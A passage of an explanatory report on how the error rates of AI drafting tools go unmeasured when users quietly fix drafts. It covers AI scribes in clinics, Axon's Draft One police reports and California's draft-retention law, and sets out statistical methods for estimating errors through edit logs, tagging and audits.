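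The 75% and the 28.7% can both be right because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of replies. Someone who checks one answer in ten counts fully in the survey but very little in the transcripts. Searches outside the chat widen the gap because the transcripts don't record them. Some respondents may also have overstated how often they check, which is impossible to tell from a survey alone.

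The survey tested attitudes to feedback, not behaviour. Respondents highlighted the words they liked or disliked in sample notices about AI mistakes. They liked being told that they could flag bad results and that this would help improve the tool, and they disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes. Google's programmers had buttons for this purpose and used them on 0.6% of turns. They are a different group from the American public, but approving of an invitation to give feedback clearly does not mean accepting it.

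### Why a repair costs less than a report

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked 16 people what they do when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities. The other five, including schoolteachers and retired people, used chatbots for simpler things. Six of the experienced users described finishing the work themselves. One, who found this faster than more prompting, said, "I accept a sub-optimal reply and fix it manually".

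Several users found it hard to put the problem into words, even when they knew what they wanted. Others had learned that correcting the chatbot could send it further off course. Four of the five less experienced users hadn't realized they could give feedback. The group was small, but these accounts fit another team's finding, cited by Sharma and colleagues, that just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback.

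Users addressed most of this feedback to the chatbot and could hope for a better answer in return. A report to the developer doesn't offer that. Suppose a translator spends two minutes a day correcting 30 wrong terms, at four seconds each. Describing each error in a one-minute report would take another half hour, and a translator who earns a fee per word would do it unpaid. Any improvement would come in a later version of the engine and benefit every other translator equally, so even a translator who badly wants a better engine has reason to leave the reporting to someone else.

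Reporting an error can also expose information that users would keep private by correcting it themselves. According to *Who's in Charge?*, a thumbs rating on Claude shares all the earlier turns of the conversation with Anthropic, which keeps them for longer than ordinary conversations. A lawyer who rates one bad clause could hand over the details of a client's whole matter.

The developer loses information that it can't easily get from the model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, a large model resolved the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% of the time with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. Another model judged the results, and its judgments on the real conversations agreed only weakly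 with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). On answers with planted errors, where agreement was much better (0.81), the large model improved from 86% to 96% and the small one from 43% to 78%.

The researchers first discarded about half of the users' feedback because it reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting a vegan recipe after asking for any pasta dish. They also found a reason feedback can seem useless to developers. In the real conversations where the large model fixed the problem only with the user's help, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the corrected one just 34% of the time.

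### When the repair is part of the job

Many professionals would not describe their corrections as failures of the tool. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about why they edit notes drafted by an AI scribe. The team's earlier study examined the edits but not the motives for them.

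| Reason for editing | Clinicians who gave it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 of 30 | Writing "melena", the medical term, where the draft had "black stool" |
| The norms of a specialty, and completeness | 25 of 30 | Adding whether a rheumatic disease is mildly or highly active |
| Billing, legal exposure and degree of certainty | 25 of 30 | Writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out |
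| Factual accuracy | 17 of 30 | Removing a spouse's transplant from the patient's history |

Accuracy came last among the clinicians' reasons for editing. Most were also editing for an insurer, a court or a colleague, and it is hard to tell whether such changes correct errors or reflect preferences. For example, a neurosurgeon must show that a patient tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks before the insurer will approve an operation. If the draft leaves this unclear, the surgeon adds it, and may see the addition as paperwork rather than as a correction of the scribe's omission. Other changes in the same category fixed clear errors. Clinicians said that the scribe sometimes recorded a diagnosis as definite when they had said it was only possible.

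Some clinicians had also begun to prevent errors by speaking for the AI scribe's benefit. When a patient pointed to a rash, one clinician would say aloud that it was on the right arm. Others recited their examination findings or summarized the whole visit at the end so that the software would capture it. Even a complete edit log would not show this work, because the draft is already right. A vendor that tested its scribe on these clinicians' drafts would overestimate how well it performs for clinicians who talk to the patient without narrating for the software.

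The clinicians made many specific suggestions, such as more cautious default wording and better identification of who was speaking, in 45-minute interviews for which they each received a $50 gift card. The interviews did not cover whether they had ever made these suggestions to the vendor. Nearly all of the clinicians were frequent users, so the interviews largely missed people who had given up because the drafts were too much trouble.

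Fixing problems without reporting them was common in hospitals long before AI. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or a regular meal for a diabetic patient. In 93% of cases they did what they needed to continue caring for the patient and did nothing more about the problem. One nurse who ran out of clean linen fetched some from another unit, with extra for her colleagues.

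Nurses did something to address the cause in only 7% of cases, even though mentioning the problem to a manager or the department responsible was enough to count. This is a rare direct measurement of a reporting rate, because the observers saw the problems whether or not anyone reported them. The nurses knew that someone was watching, which could have made them more conscientious than usual.

Tucker and Edmondson blamed three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths, rather than laziness or the difficulty of the problems. Health care workers learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. Efficient staffing left the nurses no time to pursue causes, and their greater independence meant managers were seldom nearby. In interviews, 70% of the nurses said they believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone, and asking for help could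 look like incompetence. Most also found working around an obstacle satisfying. Coping with these failures took an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift, and the same problems kept coming back.

A translator who fixes a mistranslated clause or a clerk who corrects a wrong deadline faces pressures similar to those on the nurse with missing linen, and in one respect worse. The nurse worked in the same building as the people who could fix the supply problem. The clerk would have to report the error to a software company, perhaps through the city's IT department, with little chance of hearing what came of it.

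Tucker and Edmondson found that managers learned of more problems when they were on the unit, and that nurses stopped making suggestions when nobody acted on them. One maker of AI scribes seems to have avoided both difficulties. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, which let clinicians type a comment during or just after a patient's visit. Between September and December 2025 they sent more than 100 comments, and the company linked each one to an internal investigation. Some led to a fix, such as new instructions to help the software distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Others showed that a clinician had misunderstood how the product worked. We can't calculate a reporting rate from these comments, because nobody knows how many faults the clinicians corrected without reporting them.

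## AI-drafted police reports and the missing first draft

Police officers who use Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon, correct an AI-drafted report and sign the result. Until December 2025, Draft One did not save the original drafts, so neither the police nor Axon could count the corrections afterward.

### How the draft disappeared

Draft One uses the audio from an officer's camera, not the video. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software transcribes the audio, and the officer selects the incident type and report length. The officer can also type or dictate further details before the software writes a narrative. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the draft contains a bracketed placeholder. The officer edits the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and either submits it or copies it into the department's own records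 system.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of the product in July 2025, based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. EFF found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. So nobody could establish how often officers corrected the software's errors, or whether a disputed sentence came from the officer or the software.

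Axon chose this design. At a roundtable about the product, a senior product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, while Draft One's text comes from the company and the officer edits it.

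EFF's distinction is important for measuring errors because a machine's draft shows what the machine got wrong, while an officer's own abandoned drafts show how the officer's wording developed. Axon's worry still has some merit, because a defence lawyer could use a mistake the officer had already fixed to cast doubt on a report that is now correct.

Axon could count the reports police drafted with Draft One, but not the corrections officers made. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist, a company representative told them that Axon tracked those reports internally, then exported the list for them.

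Axon's feedback survey has a similar gap. The survey appears when an officer discards a draft, which Axon advises doing if revising it would take longer than writing the report themselves. An officer who keeps the draft and repairs three errors doesn't see the survey, so Axon doesn't learn about those errors from it.

Without the first drafts, neither critics nor Axon could show whether Draft One's error rate was high or low. The case shows that a developer can lose evidence of its tool's error rate through a deliberate design decision, even when users are trained, legally accountable and required to review every draft. Other companies' report-writing tools may handle their drafts differently.

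### Errors that came to light anyway

The best-known error is obvious to any reader. In January 2026, police in Heber City, Utah, described an AI-written report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant told a local television station, quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), that the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The story spread because it was funny, so it is weak evidence of how often the software gets a name or a street wrong.

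Techdirt also quotes emails from officers in Lafayette, Indiana, that Forbes obtained through a public records request. They concern Form One, a different Axon product that fills in fields such as names and addresses. One officer wrote that the tool "has inaccuracies that I will have to edit", and another that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. The public would not have known about these corrections without the records request.

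*A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (May 2026), by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, is a more systematic study. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), 92 supervisors with long experience of approving reports rated 80 of them without knowing that 20 had started in Draft One. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet they did no better than chance when asked which reports involved AI. The supervisors rated AI-assisted reports and did not count errors in the raw drafts, so their ratings can't show how much officers had already corrected.

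### What California requires

In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 524, which became Penal Code section 13663. Under the law, a police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and the official report as the final version that the officer signs. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Each report must disclose that AI was used and name the program.

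Earlier versions of the bill would have preserved more records. The president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, quoted by KVPR (2025), said the original bill would have made agencies keep every draft and interim version, and welcomed the narrower law. In July 2025, the bill text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) still required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed a report, but the enacted law does not.

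The first draft and the signed report are the two most useful versions for counting corrections, because comparing them shows most of what the officer changed. The law also addresses part of Axon's concern about disclosure, because it provides that a draft is not the officer's statement.

Whether Axon can learn from the corrections is harder to determine. The law bars vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using information that an agency provides for AI processing, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. That restriction was already in the committee's July text, but the enacted law adds that a vendor "may access data processed by artificial intelligence" for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or refining the system.

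That exception clearly covers the recordings. It probably covers the drafts too, and a developer with both could measure its error rate by checking the drafts against the recordings. The officer's corrections are less clearly covered, because the officer makes them after the AI has finished processing. The signed report may fall outside both the ban and the exception, in which case the contract between the agency and the vendor would govern it.

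So the law allows a developer to study its errors, and may allow it to study the corrections, but does not require anyone to do either. The agency must keep the drafts but doesn't have to compare them with the final reports or send them to the vendor. According to the committee's analysis, Axon and its competitor Truleo say they restrict the use of agencies' data for training unless the agency opts in. The law is likely to benefit mainly judges, defence lawyers and auditors, the people EFF named when the governor signed the bill.

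Kiowa County Press reports that Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI assistance and California was the second. SmarterArticles reports that three Wyoming police departments were testing AI report-writing in August 2026, and that no law specifically required them to keep the original draft or disclose the use of AI. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further than Utah and California by refusing to accept any narrative written with AI assistance.

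### What Draft One now keeps

To comply with the law, Axon had to build a new feature, which its guide dates to December 2025. The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, had told legislators that police would only need to adjust Draft One's settings. The table compares what the law requires with what Draft One stores when an agency turns the feature on.

| Record | Required in California | Stored by Draft One |
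|---|---|---|
| The original AI draft | Yes | Yes |
| Edited versions before the final one | No | No |
| Who used the AI, and on which recordings | Yes | Yes |
| Details the officer typed or dictated beforehand | No | No, only the fact that the officer supplied some |

Draft retention is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. An agency outside California may therefore still lose every first draft unless an administrator changes the setting. Another option deletes each draft along with the recordings it was based on. Axon warns agencies not to use this option if they keep reports longer than recordings, and in California doing so could break the law.

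The stored draft also reflects some help from officers. Axon encourages them to narrate events aloud at the scene and to add details before generating the draft, which reduces later revisions. Some of the correction therefore happens before a draft exists, as it did when clinicians spoke for the AI scribe's benefit.

An auditor would also see only certain kinds of incidents. Draft One's default settings disable it for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, though agencies can change this. If an agency kept those defaults, its error rate would describe its less serious cases.

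Even so, the feature greatly improves measurement. Draft One used to keep no record of edits, but now the customer can hold that evidence. Someone still has to match each draft with its signed report, which may be in another company's records system, and check both against the recording.

### A compulsory amount of editing

Agencies can set Draft One to require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. An officer who changes less either sees a warning or cannot submit the report, depending on the setting. Axon says this is meant to ensure that officers read and revise the draft.

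Requiring a minimum amount of editing protects against officers who sign without reading, but it makes the edit rate almost useless as a measure of error. Suppose an agency sets the minimum at 20%. An officer who receives a 400-word draft has to change at least 80 words, and stops there unless the draft needs more.

| Draft | Words the officer would have changed anyway | Words changed under the 20% minimum |
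|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong street name | 2 | 80 |
| Several misheard statements | 70 | 80 |
| Confusion over who did what | 120 | 120 |
| Average edit rate | 12% | 22.5% |

The first three drafts look identical in the edit log, although one is sound and another is badly flawed. If a new version of the software halved the changes each draft needed, the average would fall from 12% to 6% without the minimum. With the minimum, it would fall only from 22.5% to 20%, and no further improvement could lower it.

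The counting rules make matters worse by treating moved words as changes, so an officer can meet the requirement by swapping two paragraphs. New text that replaces a placeholder also counts, even though it often supplies something the microphone could not have recorded, such as the smell of alcohol. An officer who has carefully read an accurate draft must still change correct text, which can create errors, as it did in the Finnish translation studies.

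To enforce the minimum, Draft One has to calculate how much an officer changed. But the guide lists no audit entry that includes that figure, so an agency that wanted it would have to compare the texts itself.

### Spy squirrels and plausible mistakes

Agencies can also have Draft One insert "obvious errors" into the narrative. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. The errors appear only after the officer accepts the draft for editing, and the officer can't submit or copy the full report without removing them. Removing them does not count towards the minimum change, and the stored original does not include them.

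These resemble the seeded errors that researchers use to measure detection rates, but they are much easier to notice. Anyone who reads the page will notice the squirrels, even if they know nothing about the incident. To notice a wrong licence plate, the officer has to remember the right one or check the recording. SmarterArticles gives the example of a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband in one version and "into" it in another. Both sentences read well, but the second could help justify a shooting.

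Officers may be unable to check the draft against the recording. By default, a new user role in Axon's system can read a recording's transcript and use Draft One, but cannot play the video or audio. If the software transcribes an address incorrectly, the transcript and the draft will match, and an officer who can't play the recording can catch the mistake only from memory.

Because the software blocks the report until the absurd errors are gone, officers will appear to have caught all of them in every submitted report. A developer that used 100% as the detection rate in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts would estimate the true error rate at 7% instead of 10%. Counting failed attempts to submit would at least measure how many officers skimmed the page, but the guide lists no audit entry for those either.

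The block has not always worked. EFF found that Axon had told the Frederick police that a bug had let officers get around these safeguards at least three times.

### The first cases in court

In two Arizona cases in late 2026, courts asked who wrote what in police reports. In one, a state trooper's report on an October 29 drunk driving arrest ended with a note that Truleo's software had helped write it. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. Fenzel released the suspect without finding probable cause but did not rule out the case proceeding.

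The second case involved Draft One. Police in Gilbert arrested a woman on November 12 after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's report carried Axon's standard acknowledgement. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge because the narrative gave too little reason to think the alleged victim had feared imminent injury. That finding did not concern the use of AI. Fenzel did find probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much the AI had contributed.

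County prosecutors had already sent police a suggested disclosure on November 10, in which officers would state that they used AI only as a writing aid, for purposes such as grammar and organization, and that all the facts came from their own investigation. That wording suits a program that tidies up an officer's notes, but it fits Draft One poorly because Draft One composes the account from a transcript and the officer then corrects it. A stored first draft would give a court better evidence than any such statement because the judge could see which sentences the officer had changed, though not whether the officer had checked the rest.

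## Ways to recover the lost error rate

Keeping the first draft, as California now requires of its police, preserves evidence of errors, but someone still has to calculate a rate from it. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the developer could not see the true error rate (e), the share of errors that users noticed (d) or the share of noticed errors that they reported (r). Several methods can recover some of this information.

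| Method | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the draft with the final text | The share of drafts edited, which is a ceiling on repairs | The reason for each edit, and errors nobody noticed |
| Logging who wrote each passage and how long it lasts | Repairs made after the user accepted the text | Faults that stay in place |
| Sorting edits by type | Repairs as a share of drafts (e × d) | Errors nobody noticed |
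| Asking for a reason during editing | The same, with the user's own explanation | Users who don't answer |
| Having a model read transcripts | Objections that users voiced but never reported | Repairs made outside the conversation |
| Auditing a random sample of drafts | e, and also d and r if auditors see the final texts | Errors that the auditors miss |

### Keeping the draft and the final text

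With paired storage, the product saves one copy of the text when the model finishes and another when the user sends, signs or commits it. If the copies differ in 27% of cases, users repaired errors in at most 27% of drafts. The method misses corrections that people make in another program.

One remedy is to give people a reason to edit inside the product. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) tested a chat design in which the user corrects a mistake directly in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues from the corrected text. After nine rounds of correction, a small model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 55% to 93%, compared with 86% when the corrections were sent as ordinary chat messages. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 10% to 69%, compared with 46%.

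In those tests, software with access to the right answers made the corrections, so the corrections were better informed than many users' would be. In a separate study, experts who used the design to refine summaries reported less fatigue and more satisfaction with the result. People would plausibly make more of their corrections where the developer can record them if doing so improved the rest of the answer, but that needs a separate test.

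A single saved copy of the final text also misses later repairs, and a check after a fixed time, like Copilot's ten-minute measure, catches only the early ones. Authorship logging, which records which lines the model wrote and when someone changes them, has no such time limit. SWE-chat tracked these changes up to the commit. A developer could track later changes by tracing each bug fix back to the lines it altered. If a programmer repaired a faulty loop the model wrote three weeks earlier, the repair would then count against the model. This method would still miss faults that programmers never find or fix by changing other code.

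Automated checks may not find such faults either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that was built from AI agents and had more than 4,000 automated tests. In each incident, the system failed for between 13 hours and 60 days while its automated indicators showed no problem. In one, a logging bug stored an error page as if it were source material, and the model turned it into a confident news analysis about a crisis at the company Hugging Face. People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output.

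A review of 15 incidents found that the system's rule-based checks had prevented none of them in advance, but that 87% could not recur unnoticed once the operator had added new checks. This suggests that automated checks are better at stopping known errors from returning than at estimating how many unknown ones remain. However, the evidence comes from a single system, and its operator classified the incidents with the help of an AI model.

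### Sorting repairs from other edits

Once a developer has both versions of a text, it needs to know why they differ. The most detailed attempt to sort edits is *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at two universities and Abridge, a maker of AI scribes. The paper analysed the part of the note that sets out the clinician's diagnosis and plan, using 30,000 anonymized patient visits from more than 50 specialties in the United States.

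The researchers first had a language model split each revised note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each reflect a single intention. A clinician who corrects a dose and shortens a sentence has made two. The researchers then developed a classification based on three questions. To test it, they compared labels from an automatic tagger built on GPT-5.5 with clinicians' judgements. This test used simulated edits to hospital summaries (described below) instead of the 30,000 real notes.

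| Question about the edit | Labels | Example of each | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Correcting a dose; turning a paragraph into bullet points | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Does the model's source material support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis from earlier notes; adding a test result the model never received | 78% (117 of 150) |
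| Would clinicians in general want it? | Global or personal | Restoring an important omission; writing "y.o." for "year old" | 52% (13 of 25) |

The question about source material matters most for an error count. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model had never received. A physician may have seen a rash that nobody mentioned aloud, or read a laboratory result after the visit. A developer who checks the draft against the recording would not count the missing information as the scribe's mistake, but one who checks it against what the note needed to contain would find the draft incomplete. The developer has to choose one of these standards before counting errors, because the choice could change the error rate considerably.

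The 45% figure is uncertain. The tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed a random 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct. Multiplying the two gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes in the review, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% is about 58% to 92%, which would put the final figure between 33% and 52%. Any notes the tagger missed would raise the estimate.

A developer also can't take the tagger's counts at face value. In the earlier example, users edited 270 drafts, 70 to repair an error and 200 for taste. A tagger that mislabelled 22% of each group would count about 55 of the real repairs and 44 of the preferential edits as repairs, for a total of 99. If the developer knows how often the tagger is wrong, it can work backwards. With R real repairs, the expected count is:

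0.78 × R + 0.22 × (270 − R)

Setting this equal to 99 gives an R of about 70. But the answer depends on a good estimate of the tagger's accuracy. If the tagger were right only 74% of the time and the developer assumed 78%, the developer would estimate about 80 repairs. Even a perfect tagger would find only the 70 errors that users repaired, not the 30 they missed.

Users know why they made a change, so the product could ask them. When a user finishes an edit, a menu might offer three choices: "the draft was wrong", "I prefer it this way", or "I added something the AI could not have known". Asking would help most with personal preferences, where the tagger did little better than chance and the clinicians often disagreed.

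The evidence for this method is indirect and somewhat discouraging. Google's programmers hardly ever used their coding assistant's rating buttons, which take one click. A menu that appears during an edit is harder to overlook, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose users make 70 edits to repair errors and 200 out of preference, and answer after half of the repairs and a fifth of the preferential edits. The developer would receive 35 answers reporting an error and 40 reporting a preference, and would conclude that 47% of edits were repairs instead of the true 26%. Making the question compulsory would remove this bias but encourage people to click whatever closes the menu fastest. Asking about a small random share of edits, and following up with people who don't answer, would annoy users less and make the bias easier to correct.

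### Training a model on users' edits

Many developers want edits mainly to train their models, and mixing different kinds of edit can make those models worse. If a model is trained to reproduce notes that contain test results missing from its input, it may learn to invent test results.

Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits, because no public collection of clinicians' edits exists. They had three small open models summarize each of 5,821 hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then revised the drafts to match the content and style of the clinician's own summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

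Training on the raw edited drafts made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the source notes. The table gives two scores, each before and after training. The first measures how closely the medical terms match the clinician's summary, and the second rates accuracy against the notes the model received.

| Model | Match with clinician's summary (0 to 1) | Accuracy against source notes (1 to 5) |
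|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A developer that looked only at the match with clinicians' summaries would have seen clear progress in all three models.

The researchers then used the tagger to undo the ungrounded edits before training. The models still improved on most measures of agreement with the clinicians, with little or no loss of accuracy. The more ungrounded edits the researchers removed, the more faithful the models became, and the gains in agreement hardly changed. Removing personal edits as well gave mixed results, perhaps because the tagger identified them poorly.

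Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays from the trained and untrained models. In eight of the ten, they judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the source than the untrained model. They judged the model trained without ungrounded edits at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine, and the model trained without ungrounded or personal edits at least as faithful in six.

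The simulated edits were probably much heavier than real ones. Qwen's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas physicians in the UC Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a note. A model trained on real edits might therefore invent less than one trained on the simulated edits. Some facts may also have looked unsupported only because the hospital database lacked the relevant notes. The experiment shows that unfiltered edits can make a model less truthful, but not how large the effect would be in Abridge's own product.

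Researchers have long relied on stand-ins for real users. In *Online Learning for Neural Machine Translation Post-editing*, Peris, Cebrián and Casacuberta (2017) updated a translation system after every corrected sentence and found that later sentences needed less correction. They used independent reference translations as the corrections because real editors would have cost too much. Snover and colleagues had shown that such references exaggerate how much an editor would change, so these tests don't show what a system would learn from real edits.

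The theory of learning from edits also depends on assumptions about users. Misra and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper, assume that people tend to change worse text into better text. If q(A→B) is the chance that a user changes draft A into text B, and p is the probability that an ideal model would write a given text, the assumption is:

q(A→B) / q(B→A) = p(B) / p(A)

For example, if an ideal model is nine times as likely to give the correct 30-day deadline as the wrong 14-day one, users must be nine times as likely to change 14 to 30 as 30 to 14. Some carelessness is acceptable, because users who read only half of their drafts would make both changes half as often, leaving the ratio the same.

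The theory also assumes that users have some chance of turning any draft into the ideal text. This assumption fails when no user notices an error, such as a wrong specialist term that looks right to all of them. More data from the same users won't help.

Given these assumptions, Misra and colleagues prove that different ways of using edits have different strengths. Training a model to copy the edited text works badly if users improve drafts only partially, but training it to prefer the edited text over the original requires only that the edit was an improvement. They therefore train several models in different ways, try them all on users, and increasingly choose the one whose drafts need the least editing. With simulated users on two writing tasks, this worked better than relying on one kind of feedback.

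That selection rule is risky with real users, because a faulty draft counts as correct if nobody edits it. The rule could favour a model whose errors are more common and harder to notice, as in the earlier example of a worse model that received fewer corrections.

### Reading transcripts with a model

Users voice many objections in conversation that they never submit as reports, as Google's programmers did. A model can search transcripts for these objections far more cheaply than people can, but it can't find errors that users missed or quietly fixed elsewhere.

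The count also depends heavily on the labels, as the two versions of Potts and Sudhof's study showed. A developer would need to have people label a random sample of transcripts, including ones where the model found no objection, and then use their labels to correct the total, as it would for an edit tagger.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one model to find passages in which users repeated a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for clarification, and a second to remove complaints it judged to reflect only one person's wishes. A person who checked 165 of the second model's decisions agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

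The same study gives developers reason to be cautious about skipping the users and asking a model to find the errors directly. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command would erase every account. Models repaired more errors when they received feedback than when they worked alone.

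The researchers then tested whether models were also worse at judging errors they had trouble repairing. They showed a larger model pairs of answers from a small model, one that fixed the planted error with feedback and one that failed to fix it without feedback, and asked it to choose the better answer. The larger model chose correctly 88% of the time when it could repair the same error without help, but only 72% of the time when it had needed feedback.

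A model judge was weakest on errors it could not have fixed itself, which are the ones a developer most needs users to report. This result comes from one judge and planted errors, and newer models may do better. But if the judge resembles the model that wrote the drafts, a developer can't assume the two make independent mistakes.

### Auditing a sample of drafts

An audit sample measures the true error rate directly, provided that it includes drafts that users neither changed nor reported.

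Suppose that users edited 27% of a product's drafts, and that auditors check 200 edited and 200 unedited ones. They find 52 faulty drafts among the edited ones (26%) and 8 among the unedited ones (4%). Weighting each group by its share of all drafts gives the estimate:

error rate = 0.27 × 0.26 + 0.73 × 0.04 = 9.9%

The 95% margin of error comes from the random variation in each group:

1.96 × √(0.27² × 0.26 × 0.74 / 200 + 0.73² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 2.6 percentage points

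The true rate is therefore probably between 7.3% and 12.5%. Checking 400 drafts at random, without separating the groups, would give a margin of 2.9 points. The developer would need about 520 such checks to match the precision of the divided sample.

Unedited drafts are essential to the estimate, even though auditors find few errors in them. If the developer checked only edited drafts and assumed that the rest were sound, it would put the error rate at 7%. Because the unedited group is so large, a few more or fewer errors found there change the estimate noticeably. Finding 4 faulty drafts in that group instead of 8 would have lowered the estimate to 8.5%, and finding 12 would have raised it to 11.4%.

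Auditors can also use the same sample to estimate how often users catch errors. Suppose they compare the 52 faulty edited drafts with their final texts and find that users repaired the error in 42 and changed something else in the other 10. Users then repaired errors in 0.27 × 42/200 = 5.7% of all drafts. Dividing by the error rate of 9.9% gives a detection rate of about 57%, if users fixed every error they noticed. If the developer received valid reports on 0.2% of drafts, users reported about 3.5% of the errors they repaired.

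Auditors need to check the AI draft against its source, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated notes, because omissions and plausible wrong details are invisible without it. They should also judge the draft before they see the final text or learn whether the user edited it. Otherwise, they may take every edit as a sign of an error and read unedited drafts less closely.

Auditors' mistakes can distort the result in either direction. If they miss a fifth of the errors, an error rate of 10% will look like 8%. If they wrongly fault one in 50 of the sound unedited drafts, they will add about 1.4 points to the estimate. A second auditor helps, although capture-recapture will still underestimate the total if both overlook the same errors. The developer can also plant known errors among the drafts to test the auditors. Wu did something similar with automated checks after discovering that 67 of them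 had been testing nothing for months.

Expert time is the main resource an audit requires. The nurse practitioners in the study by Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements of single edits, or 18 minutes each. At that speed, one person would need 120 hours to judge 400 drafts, and three people judging every draft would need 360 hours in total. Comparing two versions requires even more checking. If the developer audits 400 drafts from each version, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would require checking roughly 5,300 drafts per version.

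A model can reduce this work without replacing the auditors. Suppose it reads every draft and flags 12% as suspicious. People check 200 flagged drafts and find 140 faulty, then check 200 unflagged ones and find 4. The estimate is 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 10.2%, with a margin of 1.9 points instead of 2.6. Faults the model misses make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, because people also check a random sample of the unflagged drafts.

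### Privacy, liability and incentives

Each of these methods requires someone to keep or read material that a customer may want to protect. An audit is especially intrusive because the auditor needs the source, such as a client's contract or a recording of a patient, as well as the draft. But the developer doesn't need any of this material to calculate the error rate. A hospital could have its own staff do the audit and send the developer five numbers: the share of drafts edited, the sizes of the two samples and the number of faulty drafts in each. The developer would learn how often its product fails, but would need examples to find out why.

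Edit logs also record how individual employees work. Physicians' edit rates varied widely in the UC Davis pilot, and a manager could use such figures to rank employees. The ranking would be unfair, because a low rate can reflect good drafts as well as careless reading. It would also make the data less reliable, because employees who knew that the manager counted edits might add pointless ones to look diligent, or correct drafts in another program to look fast. Removing names from the log reduces this risk, but it also prevents the developer from adjusting for differences between users.

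Customers may fear that the records would be used against them in a lawsuit. If a wrong deadline reached a resident, a lawyer could use the city's audit to show that officials knew about the 10% error rate and still gave clerks too little time to check. Axon had similar concerns about disclosure when it chose not to keep police drafts. But the city could also use the records to show that it looked for errors and usually fixed them. A customer that never measures the error rate avoids creating this evidence, but its residents still receive the wrong letters.

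Measures also become less reliable when money depends on them. Suppose a vendor promises that users will change no more than 8% of the words in its drafts, and they currently change 40 words out of 400, or 10%. The vendor could meet the target by improving the model, or by adding 100 unnecessary but harmless words that nobody bothers to delete, since 40 words out of 500 is 8%. A translator whose pay rises with the amount of editing has an incentive to raise the rate by making unnecessary changes.

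An audit is harder to manipulate if someone independent of the vendor selects the drafts after users have finished with them. The vendor may still press for a narrow definition of an error, so both sides should agree on the definition before anyone draws the sample.

### What the EU AI Act requires

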